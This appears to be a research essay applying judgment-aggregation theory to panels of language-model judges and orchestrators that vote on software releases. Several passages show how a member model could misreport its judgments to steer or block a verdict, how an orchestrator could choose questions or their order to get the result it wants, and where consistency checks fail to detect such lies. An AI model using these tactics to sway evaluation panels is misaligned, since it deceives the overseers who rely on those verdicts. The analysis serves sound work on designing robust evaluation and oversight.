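The drawback is that every member gets a veto. Suppose each of nine models wrongly objects to 5% of good changes, and their errors are independent. At least one of them will then object to about 37% of good changes. Shared errors would lower that figure, but they would also weaken the case for having nine models. Non-manipulability also doesn't stop a member from blocking releases for reasons unrelated to its own judgment, such as a badly written instruction, because a single no is enough. In the release example, the record is also as misleading as the one premise-based voting produces when members are strategic.

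Nehring and Puppe also show which standards allow this escape. If one reason is enough for the conclusion, the default becomes yes. For example, a committee that must call in a human whenever a change touches security code or breaks an interface can let any single member trigger the call. If a standard mixes the two forms, such as "release if it works and is either safe or easy to undo", only dictatorships remain. The same is true of a pass mark on a total score. In their example, a candidate needs ten points over research and teaching, and the committee votes on every threshold for each subject as well as on the total. If some members give 4 and 6 and the others give 6 and 4, the unanimity rule credits the candidate with 4 and 4, although every member's own total is ten. Panels of models that add up rubric points would face the same problem if they had to reach a panel view on each criterion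 as well as on the total.

### Giving up one of the conditions

*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) shows that most textbook examples of contradictory majorities have agendas that escape dictatorship, but that a stronger requirement to respect consensus brings it back for nearly all of them. Designers who cannot accept vetoes, or whose standard is more complicated, have to give up one of the theorem's conditions.

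Universal domain is tempting, because the profiles that cause trouble may be rare. Majority voting is consistent, for example, whenever the members are unidimensionally aligned. This means that we can line them up from left to right so that, for each proposition, all the members who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. Suppose the models differ only in strictness:

| | a: it works | b: it is safe | c: release it |
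|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (lenient) | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
| Model 3 (strict) | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

With an odd number of members, every majority includes the member in the middle, so the majority verdict is that member's judgment set, here Model 2's. The members in the original release profile cannot be lined up this way. Only Model 1 accepts c, so it must be at one end, but then Model 2 and Model 3 would both have to be next to it, Model 2 because of the votes on a and Model 3 because of the votes on b.

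An orchestrator can choose models that seem to differ mainly in strictness, but it cannot guarantee that their judgments on the next case will fit a single ordering of the models. A panel of specialists that each check for a different problem is the least likely to fit one. Dietrich and List mention the hypothesis that group deliberation brings members to see a decision along one dimension. For language models, any such benefit would have to be weighed against the risk that members who agree on a wrong answer will persuade a correct member to change its view.

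An orchestrator might therefore use the majority verdict when it is consistent and refuse everything when it is not. A member can manipulate this rule by misreporting its beliefs. In the table above, suppose Model 3 falsely reports that the change is safe. The majority now accepts a and b but refuses the release. Because these verdicts are inconsistent, the committee falls back to {not-a, not-b, not-c}, which is exactly what Model 3 believes.

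Collective rationality requires verdicts to be both consistent and complete. Dietrich and List consider inconsistent verdicts unattractive, and an automated pipeline would have trouble acting on one, but incomplete verdicts are sometimes tolerable. Conclusion-based voting gives up completeness, as does requiring a supermajority of m votes to accept any proposition, negations included. The supermajority rule is non-manipulable, and its verdicts are always consistent if and only if m > n − n/z, where n is the number of members and z is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. A minimal inconsistent set is a set of propositions that cannot all be true together, but can be once any one of them is removed.

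To see why m is high enough, suppose the committee accepts all z propositions in such a set. At most n − m members reject each proposition, so there are at most z(n − m) rejections in total. Every member is consistent and therefore rejects at least one proposition, so there are at least n rejections. Both bounds can hold only if m is at most n − n/z.

For the release committee with its standard fixed, the largest such set is {a, b, not-c}, so z = 3. A committee of nine then needs at least seven votes, and a committee of three needs all three. Adding conditions raises the threshold. With five conditions, z is 6 and a committee of nine needs eight votes. Once z reaches the number of members, only unanimity is safe.

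A consistent verdict can still omit conclusions that follow from it. Suppose seven of nine models find that the change works, seven find that it is safe, and only five find both. The committee then accepts that the change works and that it is safe, but has no view on whether it is both. If the pipeline treats "no view" as a refusal, the verdict is again complete and contradictory, so the pipeline has to send such cases elsewhere, such as to a human. Eckert and Herzberg show that if the verdict must also include everything that follows from it, then under independence and on suitably connected agendas the rule is oligarchic even when verdicts may be incomplete. Requiring completeness as well makes it dictatorial.

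Dropping responsiveness helps even less. A committee that always finds the change unsafe and refuses it can still take a non-manipulable majority vote on whether the change works, but it will never release anything. Dietrich and List's Theorem 3 shows that on some agendas with especially rich connections, even requiring that the rule not always give the same verdict leads to dictatorship.

Engineers can accept a dictator, even though theorists of democracy rule that out. An orchestrator can let its best model decide alone, which ends strategic voting because the other members no longer have a vote. This gives up any accuracy that pooling the members' judgments would have added, and the dictator may still be wrong or misled.

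### Asking for less protection

The remaining condition is non-manipulability, which most of the later work weakens. Premise-based voting always prevents full manipulation, Dokow and Falik's term for a lie that wins an issue and loses none. A false report can change the verdict only by moving the committee's result on some premise away from the liar's true judgment, so the liar loses that premise. As the case with two conclusions showed, premise-based voting does not always prevent Hamming manipulation, where the liar wins more issues than it loses.

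*Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation* (Botan and Endriss, 2020) weakens strategy-proofness to rule out only Hamming manipulation, and only when the majority verdict is consistent either before or after the lie. Three rules meet this weaker requirement. The Kemeny rule picks the consistent verdict with the fewest disagreements, the Slater rule keeps as many majority decisions as it can whatever their margins, and Leximax gives priority to the largest majorities. None of the three is strategy-proof in general, even for members who count issues equally.

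The proof combines two facts. A lie can only move the majority verdict further from the liar's true judgments. And if the majority verdict is consistent either with or without the lie, the verdict these rules choose in the other case is at least as close to that case's majority verdict as the consistent one is. By the triangle inequality, the liar ends up no closer to its own judgments than if it had been honest. Adopting the majority verdict whenever it is consistent is not enough on its own. The Dodgson rule, which changes as few individual votes as possible to make the majority consistent, does this and still fails the test, as does the fixed fallback that Model 3 exploited. Under the Kemeny rule, Model 3's false vouching would produce a three-way tie in which no verdict is closer to its judgments than the one it would get by voting honestly.

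Botan and Endriss point out that if the reported majority verdict is consistent, the designer can conclude that it did not come from a profitable lie. This guarantee depends on their assumptions about members' motives. When Model 2 blocks the release under the Kemeny rule by rejecting everything, as described earlier, the reported majority verdict is consistent. By their count, Model 2 gains nothing, because it trades agreement on a for agreement on c. But if Model 2 cares only about the release, it has achieved its goal, and the check would not detect the lie. The check would also miss Models 2 and 3 lying together, since the guarantee covers only one liar at a time. *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*, by Botan, Novaro and Endriss, treats joint misreporting as a separate problem.

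Terzopoulou and Endriss instead limit what a member knows. In their model, a member lies only if lying gives it a better result at some profile it considers possible and a worse result at none. Giving members less information then never makes a strategy-proof rule manipulable, and it makes some manipulable rules strategy-proof. The plurality rule, which adopts the judgment set that most members submit, is manipulable when members know all of each other's judgments but strategy-proof when they know nothing about them.

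In premise-based voting, the effect of secrecy depends on how much members care about the conclusion. Terzopoulou and Endriss give the example of a committee of five that grants tenure only if majorities approve a candidate's research, teaching and service. Alice approves of the research and the service but not the teaching, so she opposes tenure. Research passes by three to two and service by four to one. If she knows this, she can block tenure by voting against the research, while voting against the service would achieve nothing. Suppose she cares mainly about the result but also slightly about the record. If she doesn't know which vote is close, any lie might falsify the record for no gain, so she votes honestly. Terzopoulou and Endriss report that withholding a negligible amount of information is enough to keep members like her honest. If she cares about tenure alone, secrecy doesn't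 help, because voting no on everything can never hurt her.

An orchestrator can keep language models from seeing one another's votes more easily than a university can stop professors from talking. But the models share mistakes, which suggests that one of them could often guess what the others will report, so hiding the votes may be less effective than it seems. The result also assumes that a member never risks a worse verdict, so it does not cover a model that would accept a small chance of a worse verdict for a large chance of a better one.

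Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters relax the demand in another way, by assuming that all members want the correct verdict. Honesty then has to be a member's best choice only when the other members are honest, not for every possible set of votes. This is easier to satisfy, but it still requires the carefully tuned quotas discussed earlier.

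## Changing the verdict by choosing the questions

An orchestrator can steer a committee even when every member reports honestly, by choosing which questions the members answer. In Dietrich's example, the chair of a central bank's board wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that two of the three members think they won't. He therefore replaces that proposition on the agenda with two others, that the economy will grow and that growth implies inflation.

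| Proposition | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise (removed by the chair) | yes | no | no | no |
| The economy will grow (added) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Growth implies inflation (added) | yes | yes | no | yes |

Each new proposition wins by two votes to one, and together they entail that prices will rise, which only Member 1 believes. The chair got this result without anyone lying or changing their mind.

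Under his plan, the board would have had no view on prices if it had rejected growth but accepted that growth implies inflation. *Judgment aggregation* (Dietrich, 2006) shows how to remove this risk, using the example of a cabinet that disagrees about education spending. For the bank, the chair would replace "growth implies inflation" with "there will be growth if and only if there is inflation". Members 1 and 2 accept this and Member 3 rejects it, so the board reaches the same conclusion, but now any pair of answers determines its view on whether prices will rise.

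### Three ways to ask about one release

The same device works on the release committee. The orchestrator can ask whether the change works (a), whether it is safe (b), and whether those two questions have the same answer.

| | a: it works | b: it is safe | a and b have the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

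Any two of these answers determine the third, so the orchestrator needs to ask only two of the questions. It can derive the remaining answer, even if that answer is whether to release the change (c).

| Questions asked | Majority answers | What follows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | yes, yes | it works and is safe | release |
| a, same answer | yes, no | it works but is unsafe | refuse |
| b, same answer | yes, no | it is safe but doesn't work | refuse |

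The three pairs of questions produce the judgments of Model 1, Model 2 and Model 3 respectively. By choosing the pair, the orchestrator chooses which model the committee will agree with, even though every answer gets two votes. A reviewer might naturally ask whether a change achieves one of its aims at the expense of the other, which is much the same as the contrived-looking question about sameness.

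Bigger committees and wider margins don't remove the problem. If three of nine models think the change works and is safe, three think it works but isn't safe, and three think it is safe but doesn't work, the committee votes six to three that it works, six to three that it is safe, and six to three against it being both. Only the supermajority from the previous section, seven votes out of nine, would prevent the reversal, and it can leave some questions open.

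### Scope and three kinds of insensitivity

A judgment set settles a proposition if it entails either the proposition or its negation. The scope of an agenda is the set of propositions that every consistent and complete judgment set on that agenda settles. It contains every proposition you can build from the agenda's propositions with "and", "or" and "not". The agenda {a, b}, which lists one proposition from each issue, distinguishes four cases: the change works and is safe, works but is unsafe, is safe but doesn't work, or neither works nor is safe. Its scope therefore has 16 propositions, one for each subset of the four cases.

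Two agendas are equivalent if they have the same scope. All three pairs of questions in the release example are equivalent. The agenda with c alone is not equivalent to them, because a refusal doesn't show which condition failed. In 2006 Dietrich called a switch between equivalent agendas logical agenda manipulation. Such a switch is enough to reverse the release decision, even though the orchestrator only frames the same problem in different terms.

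In the 2016 paper, Dietrich supposes that the orchestrator chooses from a list of feasible agendas and that the committee has a rule for each of them. The list may leave out agendas that are too long or off the topic, but it must allow the orchestrator to ask any single question on its own. Every rule must give a consistent and complete verdict at every profile. Dietrich defines three ways in which such a collection of rules, an aggregation system, can be insensitive to the agenda:

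- Basic insensitivity: if a proposition is on two feasible agendas, the committee reaches the same judgment on it under both.
- Full insensitivity: the same holds for every proposition in the scope of both agendas, including those on neither list.
- Focal insensitivity: the same holds for every proposition in the scope of both agendas that all the members accept.

A committee violates basic insensitivity if it uses premise-based voting on {a, b, c} but takes a simple majority when the orchestrator asks about c alone. With the three models' opinions, it accepts c in one case and rejects it in the other. Switching from {a, b} to {a, same answer} violates only full insensitivity, because the only issue on both lists is a, whether the change works, and "yes" wins either way.

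Focal insensitivity fails in the report's opening case, where a release must meet three conditions and each of three members rejects a different one. Majority votes on the conditions approve a release that every member would refuse if asked directly.

The chair's original trick technically violates none of the three, because his replacement agenda doesn't always settle whether prices will rise, so that proposition lies outside its scope. The "if and only if" version does violate full insensitivity.

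### What insensitivity requires

Dietrich's Theorem 2 states that an aggregation system is basically insensitive exactly when its rules are independent and coherent. Coherence requires that when the orchestrator adds issues, whatever the members think about the original issues, they could judge the new ones in some way that leaves the committee's original verdicts unchanged.

Asking one question alone shows why independence is necessary. Suppose the same members accept a proposition p at two profiles, but a rule accepts p at one and rejects it at the other. If the orchestrator asks only about p, the two profiles look identical, so the committee gives the same answer at both and contradicts the longer agenda's result at one of them. Conversely, if a rule is independent, its result on p depends only on who accepts p, and coherence makes that result match the one the committee would reach if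 asked about p alone. Any two agendas that contain p therefore lead to the same result on it.

Independence is the counterpart of Arrow's condition on elections, which had a similar motive. According to *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022), Arrow's main argument for that condition was the need to prevent agenda manipulation.

Full insensitivity extends both requirements (Theorem 3). The rules must be independent on the whole scope, so even the committee's implied judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, explicitly or by implication. The rules must also cohere whenever one agenda's scope includes another's, so equivalent agendas must have equivalent rules.

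Theorem 4 connects focal insensitivity to another condition, implicit consensus preservation, which requires that if every member's judgments entail a proposition in the scope, the committee's judgments entail it too. A system satisfies this condition exactly when it is focally insensitive and adopts any judgment set that all the members share. The condition forces the committee always to adopt the judgment set of one of its members. In a committee of three models, for example, the proposition "Model 1 is right about everything, or Model 2 is, or Model 3 is" lies in the scope, and every model's judgments entail it. The committee's judgments must therefore entail it as well, which is possible only if they match one model's judgments on every question. This isn't yet a dictatorship, because the committee may adopt a different member's judgments in each case.

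### Where only a dictator is left

Dietrich combines these characterisations with three impossibility theorems, one of them new. In the table, "respects unanimity" means that the committee adopts any judgment set that all its members share.

| What the system must satisfy | Agendas on which it must be a dictatorship | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic insensitivity, and respects unanimity | strongly connected | Corollary 1 |
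| Full insensitivity | more than one issue (a rule with a constant verdict is also possible) | Corollary 2 |
| Basic and focal insensitivity, and respects unanimity | more than two issues, and not nested | Corollary 3 |

An agenda is strongly connected if it is path-connected and has a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we negate two of its members. The release agenda is strongly connected if the models also vote on the standard. It then includes the inconsistent set of a, b, the standard and not-c, which becomes consistent when we negate a and b.

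If the standard is fixed, the agenda is not path-connected and Corollary 1 does not apply. Unanimity with "no" as the default then achieves basic insensitivity without a dictator, because the committee accepts c only if every model does, whatever else is on the agenda. Corollary 3 still applies, so this rule must fail the focal test. In the release example, the committee concludes that the change doesn't work and isn't safe, although every model accepts that at least one of these conditions holds. An orchestrator that asked only whether at least one condition holds would get a unanimous yes.

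Corollary 3 rests on the new result, Theorem 1. The theorem states that, for committees of at least three, every independent rule that preserves implicit consensus is a dictatorship exactly when the agenda has more than two issues and is not nested. The release agenda {a, b, c} meets both conditions. Two-issue agendas don't require a dictator because any two majorities share a member. When an odd committee votes on a and b, at least one member therefore agrees with the majority on both issues, and the committee adopts that member's judgment set. But if the orchestrator may also choose a larger agenda that has a dictator and contains the small one, coherence makes that dictator decide the small agenda too.

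Part of the reason Corollary 2 covers nearly everything is that, under full insensitivity, whether the committee adopts a particular complete account of the case depends only on which members hold that account. Suppose that in the release example it adopts Model 1's account, that the change works and is safe. If Model 2 then switches to Model 3's view, Model 1 is still the only member holding its account, so the committee must still adopt it, even though the other two members now agree with each other. Dietrich's 2006 proof extends this to a dictatorship over every case. If the committee instead adopts the account that nobody holds, the proof shows that it must always reach the same verdict.

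### Agendas made of thresholds

An agenda is nested if its issues form a series in which each proposition entails the next. Dietrich's example is a set of forecasts that prices will grow by at most k percent, for different values of k. Suppose the release committee votes separately on whether a change will cause problems for at most 1, at most 2 and at most 3 percent of users. Model 1's estimate is 0.5 percent, Model 2's is 1.5 and Model 3's is 4. The majority rejects the 1 percent threshold and accepts the other two, as Model 2 does.

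Majority voting always works this way on nested agendas with an odd number of members. Each member's judgments amount to a cut-off point, so the members line up from lenient to strict, and the majority sides with the middle member. The orchestrator can add a 5 percent threshold or drop the 1 percent one without changing any other result. A scale from 1 to 6 is also a nested agenda, with five issues from "at least 2" to "at least 6", so a panel that takes the median score has the same protection.

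The protection covers basic and focal insensitivity, but not full insensitivity. The threshold votes imply that between 1 and 2 percent of users will have problems, but if the orchestrator asks directly whether the figure lies in that range, only Model 2 votes yes. An orchestrator that is allowed to ask about both thresholds and ranges can therefore still reverse a judgment.

### Opinions that stay put

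The argument rests on premises that Dietrich set out in 2006. Members hold consistent and complete judgments on every agenda, and their judgments on different agendas are consistent with one another. The committee's verdicts are also consistent and complete, and it uses the same method to decide a proposition whatever else is on the agenda. The claim that independence on the whole scope protects against every form of agenda manipulation also requires monotonicity, meaning that extra support never hurts a proposition and a logically weaker proposition is never harder to accept than a stronger one.

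The most important of these assumptions for language models is that members' opinions don't change with the agenda. Dietrich points out that if they did, the orchestrator could manipulate the committee in further ways, which his model leaves out. There is evidence that people's opinions are less stable than this. In two experiments on the doctrinal paradox, Bonnefon found that describing the judgments positively or negatively could reverse people's preferences between procedures and greatly change the collective judgments they endorsed.

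A language model may answer yes to a, no to b and then, in a separate call, yes when asked whether a and b have the same answer. An orchestrator can exploit this inconsistency by searching for wording that produces the answer it needs. But the inconsistency also makes its plan less reliable, because it can no longer infer the answers to new questions from the answers to old ones.

The analysis covers an orchestrator's opportunities to change the verdict, not its motives. To use an opportunity deliberately, the orchestrator must have some idea of the members' opinions, as the bank's chair did. A program can estimate them by running the panel on several lists of questions before the official vote. When the agenda is long, working out which questions to drop is itself a computational problem.

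### Asking for less

Independence would have a drawback even if it led to no dictators. A committee that satisfies it must decide on a release by looking only at the votes on the release itself, so it cannot approve the release on the grounds that it found that the change works and is safe. Dietrich concluded in 2006 that independence conditions are "inherently problematic" for this reason.

Implicit consensus preservation also rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose three models rank four versions of a change. Each has a different favourite, but all three put version X second, and the lower places are spread evenly. The Borda rule gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, so X wins with six points to four for each of the others. Implicit consensus preservation forbids choosing X, because all the models agree that it is second best. Dietrich himself uses the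 Borda rule to show how demanding the condition is.

He defends the condition by arguing that it doesn't depend on how the orchestrator frames the problem. The usual unanimity requirement, that a committee accept any proposition on the agenda that all its members accept, does depend on the framing. In the release example, no answer on the agenda {a, b} is unanimous, so the requirement has no effect. On the equivalent agenda that lists the four possible cases separately, every member rejects the case in which the change has neither virtue, so the committee must reject it too.

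Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, make independence from framing their central requirement. They find reasonable rules that satisfy it, but these have undesirable consequences, such as failing to treat members alike. For example, if four members each hold a different one of the four possible combinations of answers on a and b, a rule that treats members alike and does not depend on the choice between equivalent questions has no basis for picking one combination. They avoid the problem by allowing incomplete verdicts.

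In 2006, Dietrich proposed requiring independence only for a chosen set of premises and deriving the other verdicts from them. The premises should be logically independent, meaning that every combination of answers to them is possible. Premise-based majority voting then always gives consistent verdicts. If the premises also settle everything on the agenda and the number of members is odd, this is the only rule that always gives consistent and complete verdicts, treats members alike, uses the same method for every premise and its negation, and is monotonic on the premises.

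This does not help with the release example, because {a, b}, {a, same answer} and {b, same answer} all meet Dietrich's test for premises. The proposal stops an orchestrator from reversing the judgment on a premise by adding or removing other questions, but somebody still has to choose the premises, and Dietrich left open how. Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, generalises the idea by letting the judgment on a proposition depend on whichever propositions are relevant to it, so the designer has to specify the relevant ones.

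A bad choice of premises can override even a unanimous judgment. *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) gives an example that applies directly to the release committee. If a, b and c are the premises, the majority accepts a and b but rejects c, so the committee must conclude that the standard linking them is false, even though all three models accept it.

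They therefore ask what happens if a rule must be independent on the premises but respect unanimity on every proposition on the agenda. For committees of at least three that always give consistent and complete verdicts, they prove that only a dictatorship on the premises is possible exactly when three conditions hold:

- Some minimal inconsistent set contains at least three premises.
- Some minimal inconsistent set becomes consistent when we negate an even number of its premises.
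- Chains of conditional entailments, which may use other propositions on the agenda as assumptions, link every premise to every other.

If the premises also settle everything else on the agenda, the dictator decides that too.

When a and b are the premises and the standard is fixed, only the condition about negating premises holds, and premise-based majority voting respects unanimity. If one majority accepts a and another accepts b, at least one member belongs to both and so accepts both premises. The committee therefore never releases a change that everyone opposes. If the models also vote on the standard as a third premise, all the conditions hold and the dictatorship result applies again.

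A fixed standard with three conditions is an intermediate case. It lacks the chains, so non-dictatorial rules exist, such as unanimity with "no" as the default. But Dietrich and Mongin show that a monotonic rule that uses the same method for every premise and its negation must be a dictatorship if it respects unanimity. Majority voting therefore cannot respect unanimity here, as in the example of the release that all three members oppose. Splitting one condition into two can move a committee from the safe case into this one.

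### Rubrics and sub-questions for language-model judges

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys the shift in language-model evaluation from single overall verdicts towards lists of separate criteria. Benchmarks for instruction-following, research replication and medical chat now collect a yes or no on each criterion, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This shift from conclusion-based towards premise-based judging makes whoever writes the rubric an agenda setter. The agenda setter can also be a program. *SESSE* (2026) describes a system that collects cases where a judge made mistakes, turns them into a bank of sub-questions and combines the votes on these to choose the better of two answers.

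No published experiment appears to test Dietrich's results on a panel of models. A direct test would give the same judges logically equivalent lists of questions, check whether each judge's answers are logically consistent, and compare the panel's verdicts. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five judges assess every item under three rubrics and two answer orders. That structure would suit the test, but the rubrics differ in strictness or in the procedure the judge should follow, not in which equivalent questions they contain. Other studies show that verdicts vary with the rubric, but they don't separate the effect of the agenda from changes in the standard or in the judges' opinions.

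The choice of rubric can affect a verdict more than the choice of judge. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) regraded reports under six versions of a rubric, with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as judges. Across 4,806 checks, the judges' answers agreed 97.0 to 98.1% of the time, and their overall verdicts agreed on 98.6 to 99.5% of reports. A rubric that had gone through four rounds of unchecked revision failed in the same way under all three judges, so switching among them would not have corrected it. All three models come from Anthropic, so some of the agreement may reflect shared tendencies.

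The closest evidence on a voting panel comes from *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), in which three judges assessed factual claims by majority vote. The study measured how often the panel chose a side on claims with conflicting evidence. With three possible answers, the panel did so for 88.7% of these claims, slightly more than a single judge (84.0%). Adding a fourth answer reduced the panel's rate to 18.7%. In 13 of the 27 remaining cases with complete votes, two judges had outvoted a third that declined to take a side; in the other 14, all three made the same mistake. The rate fell to 10.0% when any one judge's report of conflict decided the result. The two agendas were not equivalent because the fourth answer changed what the panel could express, so the result is closer to the chair's original trick than to the release example.

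In studies of single judges, the effect of changing the criteria varies widely. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested how well judges predict which of two pieces of code people prefer. A rubric that scored each piece separately matched people's choices 47.5% of the time, and replacing the sum of the scores with a final side-by-side judgment raised this only to 50.3%. Another set of criteria, applied to both pieces side by side, reached 61.8%, against 60.4% for a single overall judgment. On a common set of pairs, the gap between 47.5% and 61.8% means at least one verdict in seven differed. *Judge Anything* (2025) found that rubrics and checklists generally improved scores for individual outputs but could make comparisons between two outputs worse.

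When researchers match the prompts more carefully, the differences shrink. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared a judge that splits an answer into separate claims with one that applies a matched rubric to the whole answer. Each of four judges assessed 200 questions per dataset. For both Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6, splitting was better on 12 questions and worse on none. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the advantage rested on four questions and was not statistically significant. Splitting a question into parts can therefore change some verdicts even under fairly controlled conditions, but it made no difference to accuracy for most questions in this experiment.

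Other results cast doubt on the assumption that a model has stable judgments to aggregate. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that checking several rubric items at once saves effort but lowers accuracy. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that when a prompt scores several criteria together, their order also shifts the scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) gave one model the same rubric in its original form, in reverse order and in different words. Scores tended to shift more with methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than with methods that adjusted the scores afterwards.

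*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents the most serious challenge to the assumption. Researchers took 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark and used a small model to reverse the meaning of the grading criteria, leaving the conversations and responses unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time. It did so in only 16.8% of cases for responses from Gemma and 32.2% for LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. But a judge that answers yes to both "it is safe" and "it is unsafe" has no consistent judgment set, which Dietrich's framework requires of every member. An orchestrator with such a judge can get the answer it wants by choosing which of the two to ask, without any clever combination of premises.

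## Changing the verdict by choosing the order of decisions

An orchestrator that cannot change the list of questions may still be able to choose their order. Under a sequential priority procedure, the committee decides the questions one at a time. If its earlier decisions entail an answer, it adopts that answer without a vote. Otherwise it takes a majority vote. The verdict is always consistent, and with an odd number of members it is also complete.

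In the release example, majorities accept that the change works (a) and that it is safe (b) but oppose the release (c). These three issues can be decided in six different orders.

| Order | First vote | Second vote | What follows | Release? | Same judgments as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a: yes | b: yes | c: yes | yes | Model 1 |
| b, a, c | b: yes | a: yes | c: yes | yes | Model 1 |
| a, c, b | a: yes | c: no | b: no | no | Model 2 |
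| c, a, b | c: no | a: yes | b: no | no | Model 2 |
| b, c, a | b: yes | c: no | a: no | no | Model 3 |
| c, b, a | c: no | b: yes | a: no | no | Model 3 |

Whatever the order, the committee decides the first two issues by two votes to one and overrides the majority on the last. It approves the release only if c is last. The three possible verdicts are the three members' own judgment sets, so by choosing the last issue the orchestrator chooses which model the committee will agree with. The orchestrator could do the same by choosing which two questions to ask, but when it chooses the order instead, the record shows an answer to every issue on the agenda and a majority behind each vote that took place.

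For the release decision alone, the six orders amount to two familiar procedures. Putting c last is premise-based voting, and every other order gives the same decision as a direct vote on c. If a majority accepts c, the same members accept a and b, so the majority results agree and the order does not matter. If a majority rejects c, the committee can approve the release only by accepting both a and b before it gets to c.

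Under the four orders that lead the committee to refuse the release, it doesn't always record the same reason. In two of them it tells the developer that the change is unsafe, and in the other two that the change doesn't work.

### When the order matters

List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, worked out when the order of decisions can change a result. In his model, an agent, which can be an individual or a group, is disposed to accept or not accept each proposition considered alone. A committee's dispositions are the results it would reach by voting on each proposition separately. The agent takes the propositions in a given order and follows its disposition on each one unless that conflicts with what it has already accepted. In that case it accepts whatever the earlier decisions imply, a rule List calls priority to the past. The theorem numbers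 below come from List's 2002 working paper of the same title.

A process is strongly path-dependent if it accepts some proposition under one order and its negation under another. By Theorem 1, this happens for a proposition p exactly when the agent is disposed to accept one consistent set of propositions that implies p and another that implies not-p. Deciding either set first produces the verdict that set implies. In the release example, the committee is disposed to accept a and b, which together imply c, but also not-c. To find out whether the order can change its verdicts, an odd-sized committee that decides by majority therefore only has to check whether its separate majority results are consistent. If they are, the order makes no difference, and if they aren't, some order reverses at least one of them.

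Weak path dependence is a milder problem, in which one order produces an answer and another leaves the question open. In the earlier committee of nine with a seven-vote threshold, a and b each have seven votes but c has only five. If c comes last, the committee accepts a and b and so approves the release. If c comes first, neither c nor not-c has seven votes, so the committee moves on and never takes a position on the release. By Theorem 3, consistent dispositions are path-dependent in this way exactly when they leave out something they imply.

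List also shows that no voting rule of the usual kind avoids this problem. If a rule treats all members alike, applies one method to every proposition and its negation, and always leads to complete verdicts, then some combination of individually consistent judgments will make the result depend on the order (Theorem 5). Unanimity with "no" as the default avoids the problem on the release agenda because it treats "yes" and "no" differently. Its results there never conflict, so no order can change them.

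The order of decisions can't change the conclusions of an individual whose judgments are consistent and include everything they imply, but many agents fall short of this. List imagines someone who is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives, that this freedom rules out compulsory national service, that national service reduces crime, and that reducing crime would justify it. This person will conclude that national service is unjustifiable if they start from freedom, but justifiable if they start from crime. In both cases, each step is a valid inference from earlier beliefs.

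*Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses order dependence to explain framing effects, in which a person decides differently when someone presents the same problem in another way. On their account, each presentation leads the person to consider the background propositions in a different order, and the orders lead to opposite judgments on the question the problem poses.

The order of questions could also change the verdict of a single language model whose earlier answers bind its later ones. If its answers in separate calls are yes to a, yes to b and no to c, the table of six orders applies to it too. If it accepts both a proposition and its negation, as some of the judges described earlier may, the verdict will be whichever one the orchestrator asks about first.

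### Which verdicts an order can reach

In the release example, every reachable verdict matches some member's own view, but a committee can also reach a verdict that no member holds. List adapts an example from Philip Pettit in which three members of a government vote on whether to raise spending on education, health and defence, and whether to raise taxes. They agree that raising all three budgets would require higher taxes, while raising one or two would not.

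| | Education | Health | Defence | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the government considers taxes first, it rules out an increase, approves the first two budgets it votes on, and must refuse the third. If it considers taxes last, as it does in six of the 24 possible orders, it approves all three budgets and is then committed to a tax rise that every member opposes.

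Dietrich distinguishes manipulating the order of priority from manipulating the agenda, and traces the study of order manipulation from List to two later works. One of them, *The Condorcet Set* (2014) by Klaus Nehring, Marcus Pivato and Clemens Puppe, shows that an orchestrator who chooses the order of sequential majority votes can reach exactly the verdicts in the Condorcet set. A consistent verdict belongs to this set if no other consistent verdict agrees with the majority on all the same issues and at least one more.

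The orchestrator can reach any verdict in the set by first asking the committee to decide the issues on which that verdict agrees with the majority. Following the majority on any other issue would then be inconsistent, because otherwise another verdict would agree with the majority on all those issues and at least one more. The earlier decisions therefore settle the remaining issues. Conversely, a sequential process departs from the majority only when its earlier decisions force it to, so its verdict always belongs to the set.

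This explains why no order in the release example produces {not-a, not-b, not-c}. That verdict agrees with the majority only on c, while Model 2's verdict agrees with it on both a and c. The size of the Condorcet set measures how much power comes from choosing the order. The set contains one verdict when the majority results are consistent, three in the release example, and four in the government's example.

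Some rules choose from the Condorcet set without an orchestrator. Leximax, for example, in effect orders the decisions by the size of their majorities. In the release example all the majorities are the same size, so somebody still has to break the tie.

### Voting early to change a later result

A member can exploit an order that someone else has set. Suppose the government considers taxes, education, health and defence, in that order, and everyone votes honestly. It rejects higher taxes, approves the education and health budgets, and then has to refuse the defence budget. Member 3 wants more spending on both health and defence but cares more about defence. If Member 3 votes against the health budget, it fails, and the defence budget can then pass because a majority supports it.

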